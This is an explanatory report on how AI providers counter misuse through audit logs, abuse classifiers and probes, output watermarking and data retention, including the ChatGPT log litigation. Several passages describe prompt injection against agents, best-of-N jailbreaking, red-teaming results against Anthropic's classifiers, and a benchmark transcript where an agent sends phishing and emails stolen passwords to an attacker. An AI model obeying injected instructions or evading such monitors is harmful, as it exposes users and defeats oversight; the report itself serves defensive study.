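# Audit logs, abuse detection and watermarking as countermeasures to the misuse of AI models

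## Misuse, repurposing and what each countermeasure can see

Companies use audit logs, abuse detection and output watermarking to counter the misuse of AI models. An audit log is a protected, time-ordered record of a system's users, inputs, outputs and actions. Abuse detection means searching that record, or monitoring use as it happens, for signs of harm, usually with software first and then human reviewers. An output watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text, images, audio or video that a detector with the right key can find.

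Companies need such measures, including monitoring after release, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop all of them. Attacks on those refusals have become somewhat less successful, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Such figures go out of date quickly.

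A provider is the organisation that develops a model or AI system and makes it available. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority, often inside its own product. For example, a bank is a deployer if its customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal wording. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so somebody chatting with a model at home is only a user.

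### What counts as misuse

For these countermeasures, misuse means using a model to cause harm or in a way that breaches the provider's terms. Official definitions differ mainly on whether misuse must be intentional. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, covers only the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, where the system itself fails. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader and includes any use outside the intended purpose that foreseeable human behaviour might lead to, with or without malice. Some academic definitions are much broader still. Seghid, Iqbal and colleagues, in *Emerging Threats in AI*, include algorithmic bias and the energy consumption of training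 among their nine domains of misuse.

The narrow sense of misuse is the workable one for building a detector, because searching user requests cannot reveal harms such as the carbon footprint of a training run. Even so, the word "deliberately" is hard to apply, because the record shows what people typed but not what they meant. A security trainer and a fraudster may ask for the same fake bank email. Providers can partly avoid this problem by forbidding a kind of output outright in their terms of use, so that the user's motive no longer matters.

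Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The people responsible ranged from suspected state groups to fraudsters with a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical.

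Nobody knows with much confidence how common misuse is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, journalists and incident databases collect individual cases of AI-enabled crime, but there is very little systematic data on its frequency and severity, partly because embarrassment keeps victims from reporting it. This lack of data matters a great deal for judging detectors.

### Hosted models, repurposed models and private copies

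The simplest case is a user who misuses a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the provider's computers. Every request goes through the provider, which can record it, search it, refuse it, mark the output and close the account.

Repurposing, as distinct from misuse, means using a model for a purpose other than the one its maker built or assessed it for. A few lines of instruction in the prompt may be enough. A company can also fine-tune the model, which changes the model itself through further training on new data, or build it into a new product. Repurposing need not be harmful. A firm that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants has repurposed it and may have broken no rule, but the original provider's tests may be weak evidence of how well the chatbot does that job.

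The best-known harmful example was an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in 2022. The drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a model that proposed new molecules and normally marked them down for predicted toxicity. While preparing a talk for a Swiss arms control conference, the company's researchers reversed that one preference. In the team's account, which Ekins presents in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the model took under six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical warfare agents. Nobody made any of the molecules. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily a model built for medicine could change direction, but left open whether any particular new molecule was as toxic as predicted.

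The work ran on the company's own server, so no outside provider had a log of it or a chance to flag it. A watermark would not have helped, because whether a machine had drawn the molecules was never in question. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that one of the team's recommendations was to offer such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model that stays with its owner. Someone other than the user would then at least be able to notice misuse.

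Under European law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes "high-risk", a legal category with heavier duties, counts as its provider from then on. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the intended purpose of a general-purpose model can be hard to discern. When the intended purpose is unclear, it is hard to tell whether a use has departed from it.

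Providers cannot see some copies of their models, chiefly those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a strong model can now run without a cloud account, an API key or any audit trail on the provider's side. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk as irreversible once the weights are released, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

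### The path of a request

Suppose a fraudster signs up to a writing app and asks for a message that appears to come from a bank. The app's maker is the deployer. The app adds its own instructions to the request and sends both to the provider's service with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to be billed. The service checks the key and passes the text to the model. The model's reply goes back through the app to the fraudster, who pastes it into an email and sends it to several thousand people.

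The app and the provider can each keep a log. The app's log has the fraudster's account, perhaps with a payment card or an internet address, while the provider's log has the API key, which belongs to the app's maker. Unless the app passes on an identifier for each user, the provider sees one customer sending a mixture of innocent and criminal requests. The key may also be stolen. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys during break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An accurate log of that key's use would have pointed to its owner, who was a victim of the theft.

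Abuse detectors can examine the request before the model answers, the model's internal activity while it works, the reply before it goes out, or the stored log days later. The choice affects what they catch, especially with agents, which are models that work in a loop and use tools such as email or a web browser. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document or message that the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user. A detector that reads only what the user typed misses this attack, because the user didn't write the instruction.

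*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 agent transcripts. On injection attacks, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99. The researchers generated many of the transcripts with a model, so the exact scores may differ on live traffic, but the test material is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

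A correct flag can still come too late to prevent harm. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 would not prevent either.

The watermark is added as the model generates the output, through small biases in word choice for text or faint patterns in the pixels for images. Unlike a log or a detector on the provider's service, it stays with the content when the content leaves the service. When the fraudster's email reaches a bank's security team, neither the app nor the provider can see it, and a surviving watermark may be the only evidence in the message itself of which model wrote it. Reading the watermark requires a detector and usually a key, so the security team depends on the provider's willingness to share them or run the check.

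Plenty of misuse leaves no published output. When an agent breaks into a company's network and copies its customer records, the harm comes from its actions, and no reader receives a text that could carry a watermark.

| Measure | Question | Who can use it | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Who did what? | The provider or deployer that keeps it, and investigators who obtain it from them | After the event, for as long as the keeper retains it | Use of other services and private copies; the person behind a stolen or shared account; the fate of an output after it leaves |
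| Abuse detection | Is this abuse? | A provider or deployer with access to the traffic or the log | During the exchange, or later on the record | The user's intention, where the text does not betray it; the parts of a scheme that run elsewhere |
| Output watermark | Did this model make this? | Anyone with the detector and the key, or with access to a checking service | After publication, whenever someone has the content in hand | Who asked for the content and why; the output of unmarked models; marks that editing has destroyed; harm done through actions |

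The countermeasures only partly cover one another's gaps. A watermark can link a published image to a model, and the provider's log may then link it to an account. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who use different AI models at different stages of an operation, alongside websites and social media accounts. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, which may look harmless on its own.

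### Error rates and rarity

Abuse detectors and watermark detectors can both miss real cases and flag innocent ones. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent people. The true positive rate means very little on its own, because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

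A third number, the base rate, is how common the target is among everything examined, and it does not depend on the detector. When abuse is rare, innocent exchanges outnumber abusive ones by so much that even a small false positive rate can fill the review queue with false alarms. The same detector, with the same two error rates, would look excellent on a test set in which half the cases were abusive.

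One part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 benign ones, a balance no provider would expect in ordinary traffic. They therefore avoid F1, a popular summary score that shifts with the proportion of harmful cases, and report the share of harmful transcripts a monitor catches while its false positive rate stays below 10 per cent. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but a mass service could not operate at a 10 per cent false positive rate, because human reviewers could not read one innocent conversation in ten. Anyone judging a vendor's detector should ask for its catch rate at a false positive rate the service can handle, and for an estimate of the proportion of harmful conversations in the service's own traffic.

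### Detecting misuse and deterring it

A countermeasure can detect misuse, and it can also deter people who expect their misuse to be detected. Companies and governments often hope one measure will do both, but showing that it detects misuse takes different evidence from showing that it deters it.

Evaluating a detector requires cases in which the truth is known independently of it, so that evaluators can count its misses. Enforcement tallies do not provide such cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts, and the analysis is useful for learning how such people work, but it cannot show what share of all abusers they were. A higher count next year might mean more abuse or better detectors. Planted test cases help, and NIST recommends that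 organisations periodically test their detection systems with red teams, people who play the attacker, though a red team can only try attacks it thinks of.

Deterrence is harder to establish because it requires evidence about misuse that did not happen. A good test would compare attempted misuse before and after a provider announced a measure, ideally against a similar service without it, and then check whether abusers had moved elsewhere. Without that check, a drop in detected abuse has at least three possible explanations: people gave up, learned to hide, or moved to a private copy of the model.

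The theoretical case for deterrence rests on attribution. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that watermarks and provenance tracking cannot prevent misuse but do make model outputs less anonymous in practice. This argument is plausible for a casual offender who uses a hosted model under a real name, but much weaker for someone who can download a model, as Zhang and colleagues object. Determined groups do not seem especially discouraged either, since Anthropic reports that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists banning accounts as the usual way to cut off access. Even if a ban deters nobody, it interrupts the operation, which is enough for some purposes.

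## Keeping an audit log that can reconstruct misuse

People usually open an audit log after something has gone wrong. Suppose the bank from the earlier example forwards the fraudulent email to the writing app's maker and asks who produced it. The maker can answer only if its log has the right fields, nobody has altered it, and the relevant records still exist.

### What to record

OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, lists in detail what to log in an AI system. Investigators can use the main fields, most of which come from that list, to answer different questions after an incident.

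| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Account, API key and, if the app passes one on, an identifier for the app's own user | Whose access produced this, and what else did they ask for? |
| Time and session identifier | In what order did things happen, and which messages belong together? |
| Model version and version of the app's standing instructions | Which model answered, and did the problem arrive with an update? |
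| Settings, such as how much randomness the model uses | Under what conditions did the model give this answer? |
| Input | What did the user ask for, and what else did the model read? |
| Output | Does the harmful text match something this model produced? |
| Safety scores, with the version of the classifier | Did the detector react at the time, and how strongly? |
| Refusals and blocked requests | Did the user keep trying after the model said no? |
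| Each tool call an agent makes, with its details and result | What did the agent do, and to which system? |
| The authority behind each tool call | For whom did the agent act, and did a person approve it? |

The user identifier can be a random code instead of a name. If the app sends the provider these codes and keeps the list that connects them to people, only the app's maker can find out who a user is.

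Settings matter because language models usually generate text partly at random. An investigator who reruns the fraudster's request may get a different email or a refusal, and neither would prove much. OWASP therefore advises keeping the input, output, model version and settings in one record.

Refusals are worth logging because a log contains little other evidence of intent, but they are easy to leave out since nothing harmful came of them. A user who asks for a fake bank email, is refused and then tries fourteen rewordings has revealed more about their purpose than a user who succeeds the first time. The safety scores may matter as evidence of what the provider knew.

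Logs of agent activity need more fields. If an office agent deletes a folder of customer records, a log of the tool call shows only that the agent deleted it. The investigator also needs to know which employee's session the agent was working in, which permissions it was using, and whether someone approved the deletion or the agent acted on its own. When several agents pass work among themselves, a shared identifier on every step lets investigators follow the task from one agent to the next. OWASP also recommends logging what agents write to their long-term memory, because an instruction that an attacker plants there may take effect in a later session.

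Many agents look up documents before they act, and one of those documents may contain a prompt injection. OWASP suggests recording an identifier and a hash (a short code computed from the content) for each passage the agent retrieves, and making a similar record each time someone adds or changes a document. An investigator can then trace a bad action to the document behind it, and from there to whoever added or changed it. Logging the full text would be simpler, but would make the log a second copy of the company's confidential files. However, a hash can only confirm that a copy matches the original, so investigators cannot recover the text if the attacker has deleted it and nobody has a backup.

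Some models write out their reasoning, which can reveal a mismatch between an agent's stated plan and its actions. OWASP warns that this text is model output and may not reflect the computation that led to the action. The written reasoning is useful as a lead, but investigators should build the timeline from inputs, outputs and tool calls.

### Making tampering visible

An intruder, an employee who has abused their access, or a company facing a lawsuit may want to remove evidence from the log. An agent with broad permissions could also delete records, so the log should be stored where the agent cannot change it. A hash chain can help detect changes made despite such protections.

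A hash function, H, turns any input into a short code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and a small change to the input gives a completely different one. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each record depends on the record and on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

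Here r_i is the record, h_(i-1) is the previous code, and || means joining the two. For example, a log might hold three records. In r_1, account 17 asks for a bank email and the model refuses. In r_2, account 17 rewords the request and the model writes the email. In r_3, account 42 asks for a recipe. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, so h_1 = H(h_0 || r_1), h_2 = H(h_1 || r_2) and h_3 = H(h_2 || r_3).

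A simplified example shows the effect of changing a record. Suppose each record is a number, and H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. The code starts at 0. An insider then changes the second record from 905 to 105 so that the record of the fraudulent email shows another account's number.

| | Original record | Original code | Record after the change | Code after the change |
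|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Second | 905 | 789 | 105 | 989 |
| Third | 268 | 791 | 268 | 191 |

The third record is the same as before, but its code has changed from 791 to 191, because the second code went into it. If the insider edits only the record, the stored 789 no longer fits. If the insider also replaces 789 with 989, the stored 791 no longer fits. (This toy function would be useless in practice, since anyone could work out another record that gives the same code.)

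The insider can still quickly recompute every code from the altered record to the end of the log. The forged chain would then be consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. The company must therefore give the latest code to someone outside its control, such as an auditor, a customer or a time-stamping service. If the auditor holds 791 and the company's log now gives 191, somebody has altered the third record or an earlier one. The auditor doesn't need to see any conversations, because a code from a real hash function does not expose the text behind it.

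Depositing the code also exposes an insider who cuts off the end of the log, since the shortened chain would otherwise pass every check. It doesn't protect records written since the last deposit, so if a company deposits a code once a day, an insider could still rewrite up to a day's records. OWASP describes a related design in which the system signs each record and an independent service stamps it with the time, so that whoever holds the signing key can't backdate a record.

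A hash chain cannot show that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the system wrote one at all. If a thief uses a stolen key, the log will correctly and permanently record that the requests came from the victim's account. Finding missing records requires a separate check, such as comparing the log with the number of requests in the billing system.

Deleting an old conversation from a chained log would break every later link. A company can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chained record. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. Somebody could still guess a short message and check the guess against the hash, so the system should mix a random value into the text before hashing and delete that value along with the text.

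### How long providers keep their records

The cost of storage doesn't explain why companies delete their logs. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day, at 10 KB each, produces 100 GB a day. Two years of logs take up 73 TB, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. Images and long agent sessions take more room, but a company with that many users could afford to store even a hundred times as much data, or 7.3 petabytes.

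The main constraints on logging are privacy and the risk of a breach. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in contracts, source code and passwords. Deleting old logs limits what a hacker, a curious employee or a court can obtain.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish retention periods for businesses and developers. OpenAI's are in its API documentation, and Anthropic's are in *How long do you store my organization's data?* Google's are in *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini API and in its abuse-monitoring terms for cloud customers.

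| Service | Ordinary traffic | Flagged traffic | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs it to prevent harm; no fixed limit | For approved customers, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 | By agreement, but Anthropic may still keep flagged text for up to 2 years |
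| Google Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period stated | No option stated |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse log unless a classifier reacts | Prompts for up to 90 days | Possible if the customer also turns off certain features |

Anthropic's pages differ slightly on how long ordinary traffic is retained. The company's retention policy specifies deletion within 30 days, while *API and data retention* describes conversation text as not retained by default, except for certain models. Customers who depend on the difference should have the retention period written into their contract.

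According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps consumers' chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its storage within 30 days. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. The limits for flagged material are the same as for businesses.

Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google Cloud customers who want zero retention must turn off default caching, which can hold data for up to 24 hours, and avoid some features altogether. For example, if they let a model consult Google Search in the standard way, Google stores the queries for up to three days and offers no setting to prevent it. Google also logs flagged prompts, but by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement, who are probably among the larger ones.

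On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability. The rule applies even to customers who previously had zero retention and those who use the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. Google Cloud now keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default when customers use these Claude models or OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families.

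OpenAI took a different position from Anthropic in August, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but proposed to look for them without keeping customers' text itself. Under its "Private Safety Processing", the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related conversations together, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI still reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models when it needs to investigate severe risks.

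Anthropic then moved partway towards the same design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to the customer's staff. While the system rolls out, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, according to *Covered Models*.

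These designs look well suited to cases of stolen keys, since the customer is the victim and wants to catch the thief. They are weaker if the customer is the abuser, because the suspect holds the evidence. The provider can still close the account based on a warning, but it may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Neither announcement explains how the provider would notice a customer altering or deleting the stored records. A hash chain could help, with the provider keeping the latest hash and the customer keeping the text.

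### Who can read the log

Encryption protects a log from someone who steals the disks or copies the files, if the keys are stored elsewhere. It doesn't stop someone who takes over an authorised reviewer's account, so companies also limit which employees can open records and for what reason.

Under Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged the content. The company logs each access, and the reviewers cannot suppress or change the log. Google similarly restricts human review of Gemini API traffic to authorised employees working through an internal platform.

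The log of who reads the records can show whether an employee looked up a former partner's or a competitor's chats, which the main log can't. It needs the same protection against tampering as the main log, and someone other than the reviewers should check it. It would also be sensible to show reviewers the flagged passage first and ask for a written reason before they open the rest of the account's history.

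Letting customers hold the encryption keys gives them more privacy, but it also lets a dishonest customer make the evidence unreadable. Google does not use customer-managed keys for its abuse logs, so a customer cannot lock Google out of them. Anthropic offers eligible organisations their own keys and a log of access to their data.

### The ChatGPT logs in court

None of these controls prevents a court from ordering a company to hand over its logs. In 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations as evidence.

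In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted from then on. The order applied even where a user had deleted a chat under a published policy or a privacy law might require deletion. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

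That continuing duty lasted about five months. The two sides agreed to end it, with some exceptions, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9.

On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and the sample did not affect business, education or API customers. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, National Law Review (2026) reports. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang considered the whole sample relevant to both the alleged copying and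 OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

OpenAI objected that this would violate its users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown that users were at risk when the data was de-identified and under a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

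In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that it had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

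The preservation order attracted attention because it overrode deletion, but it probably had little to do with the exposure of the 20 million conversations. They dated from before the order, so OpenAI must have been keeping most of them already as part of its ordinary retention. De-identification reduces the harm, but it is hard to do thoroughly on free text, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and few of them could have foreseen that their conversations would become evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles.

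A company cannot avoid this by deleting everything once somebody sues, as the request for sanctions illustrates. It needs a way to suspend deletion of the relevant records, known as a legal hold. OWASP recommends the same for security incidents, so that routine deletion doesn't destroy evidence during an investigation.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Providers mostly choose their own retention periods, but the AI Act sets a minimum for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in practice. For some systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, the logs must also include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

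Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. Article 12 sets no retention period, although OWASP describes it as calling for records over multiple years.

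These duties do not apply yet. They were due from August 2026 for many systems, but this year's amendment postponed them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The firm that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants will probably need at least six months of logs, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. Its model supplier may delete the same traffic after 30 days, so the firm must keep its own logs. Some services now make this easier. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and are separate from Google's abuse records. Logging is on by default for the main types of request in projects created since October 26, 2026.

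The Act is much less useful to the bank that received the phishing email. A general writing app is not normally a high-risk system, so these articles would not require anyone to keep the fraudster's request.

### Short retention or long

Anthropic argues for keeping data on the grounds that sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. A system that discards each conversation immediately after checking it cannot compare it with later ones. Anthropic's examples are state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and stolen business credentials, where the warning sign may be a change in the account's usual behaviour.

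OpenAI's first argument for zero retention is that many organisations have promised the people they serve that no outsider will hold their data, or have security obligations that rule it out. Some of Anthropic's customers similarly told it that they would have to notify all their clients and change contracts whenever a new party held their data, and that strict rules governed who could see legally privileged papers or drug-safety reports. Compulsory retention may stop these organisations from using the model at all.

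Both companies accept that detecting misuse requires looking across conversations, so they disagree mainly about who should hold the data. Letting customers store it may settle that for large businesses, but it does little for people who use a chatbot at home, who wrote the conversations in the ChatGPT case.

Thirty days also suits detection better than reconstruction. It may be long enough to notice a campaign while it is running, but victims and police often come with questions months later. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and deletes the rest much sooner. This seems a reasonable compromise, since most people's conversations disappear quickly, but the long-term record contains only what the classifiers flagged. If they missed a fraudster's request in March, the text will be gone when the bank asks about it in June.

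A provider could reduce that loss by keeping the account code, time, model version and a hash of the output for longer than the text. These records would still be personal data, but far less revealing than the conversation. If the bank supplied the exact email, the provider could match it to an account. An ordinary hash would no longer match if the fraudster had changed a single word, so stores of past outputs need matching methods that tolerate edits.

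## Screening single exchanges for abuse

Large providers screen requests and replies automatically, because nobody could read millions of conversations a day. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text, image or conversation is to belong to a category such as "fraud". Providers can use the score to stop a reply within seconds and to decide which conversations to keep past the usual deletion date.

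### From a written policy to a decision

A rule such as "no help with fraud" is too vague to train a classifier on, because two people applying it to the same conversations would often disagree. The provider first has to break the rule into categories that a person can check an example against. One blocked category might be messages that pose as a real company and ask for a password. A lesson on how to spot such messages would be permitted, and a fake email for a firm's own staff training would need a separate rule. Anthropic calls its list of blocked and permitted content a constitution.

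The policy must also define how much help counts as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic graded test replies by giving a language model a list of the topics that a full answer would cover. A reply had to cover a minimum number of them to count as real help, and the grader also considered whether the reply offered concrete steps. A vague paragraph on a dangerous subject would not count.

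Developers then collect examples from both sides of each line. Real abuse is scarce, so they often have a model write many of the examples. The most useful harmless examples are close to the line, because a classifier trained only on phishing emails and recipes may learn to flag any mention of a bank.

The classifier can score the request, the reply or both together. Checking the request can save the compute needed to generate a reply, but the classifier then has to work without the reply. Checking the reply alone fails when the reply looks harmless without the request. An exchange classifier scores the reply in the context of the request, while the model is still generating it.

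Someone must then choose the score at which the system acts. A common method starts from the number of false alarms the service can tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues adjusted several classifiers until each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). With 10,000 conversations, this means putting the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Two systems with this setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic, so a threshold chosen on public data needs checking on the service's real traffic.

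To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic also blocks some that are probably innocent, a band it calls a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false positives.

When a score crosses the threshold, the system can block the reply, pause it for a closer check, reroute the request to a weaker model, or queue the conversation for human review. Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Human review is too slow for a live chat and is better suited to decisions about accounts.

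### Four kinds of detector

| Method | Computing cost | Delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Almost none | Too short to notice | Flags nurses, novelists and journalists who use a listed word; misses other wordings |
| Separate classifier model | Moderate, depending on its size | Short, and it can run while the main model writes | Confuses harmful and innocent requests on the same subject; weak on abuse unlike its training examples |
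| Probe on the main model's internal activity | Almost none | Too short to notice | Can flag more innocent science; needs retraining for each new model |
| Language model as judge | Highest, sometimes close to the cost of the answer itself | Often seconds | Handles context better, but can give different verdicts on similar cases |

Probes need some explanation. While a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

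z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the total, z, into a probability of harm.

One odd token could set off a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the average of z over 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 6 and the other 15 score −2. The first token alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the average is −1.5, which gives 18%.

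The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A language model used as a judge reads the conversation alongside the policy and decides which category, if any, applies. It can tell a staff-training exercise from a real scam if the conversation contains enough clues. Running the judge on every exchange would be expensive, so providers usually use a cascade, in which a cheaper detector screens all exchanges and passes only the suspicious ones to the judge. The detector can raise many false alarms without much harm, because they only require some extra computing and no user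 sees them.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, used one model to check requests and another to check replies. They guarded against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic red-teamed them for thousands of hours. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made them hard to deploy.

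The January 2026 version is a cascade. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including a newer version of the 2025 pair. They defined a serious weakness as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

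| Design | Computing cost (pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. If the newer pair also added about 23% to the cost of running the model, the final design would add less than 1%. Whether refusals improved depends on the comparison, because the final design's refusal rate is far below the 0.38% of 2025 but slightly above the rates of the two designs before it.

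The evidence on robustness is thinner. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the final design got detailed answers to all eight questions. But testers found one weakness in it and two in the plain exchange classifier, a difference too small to show that the final design is stronger. Expert attackers outside the paid testing programme did find a method that worked across the questions against the cascade of two classifiers, though it took much effort and automated tools. The hours are best read as a measure of how much work an attack takes. They provide little evidence about fraud or harassment, which would need their own categories and tests.

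### What providers run now

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately accepted a crude classifier so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which is now Claude Opus 5.

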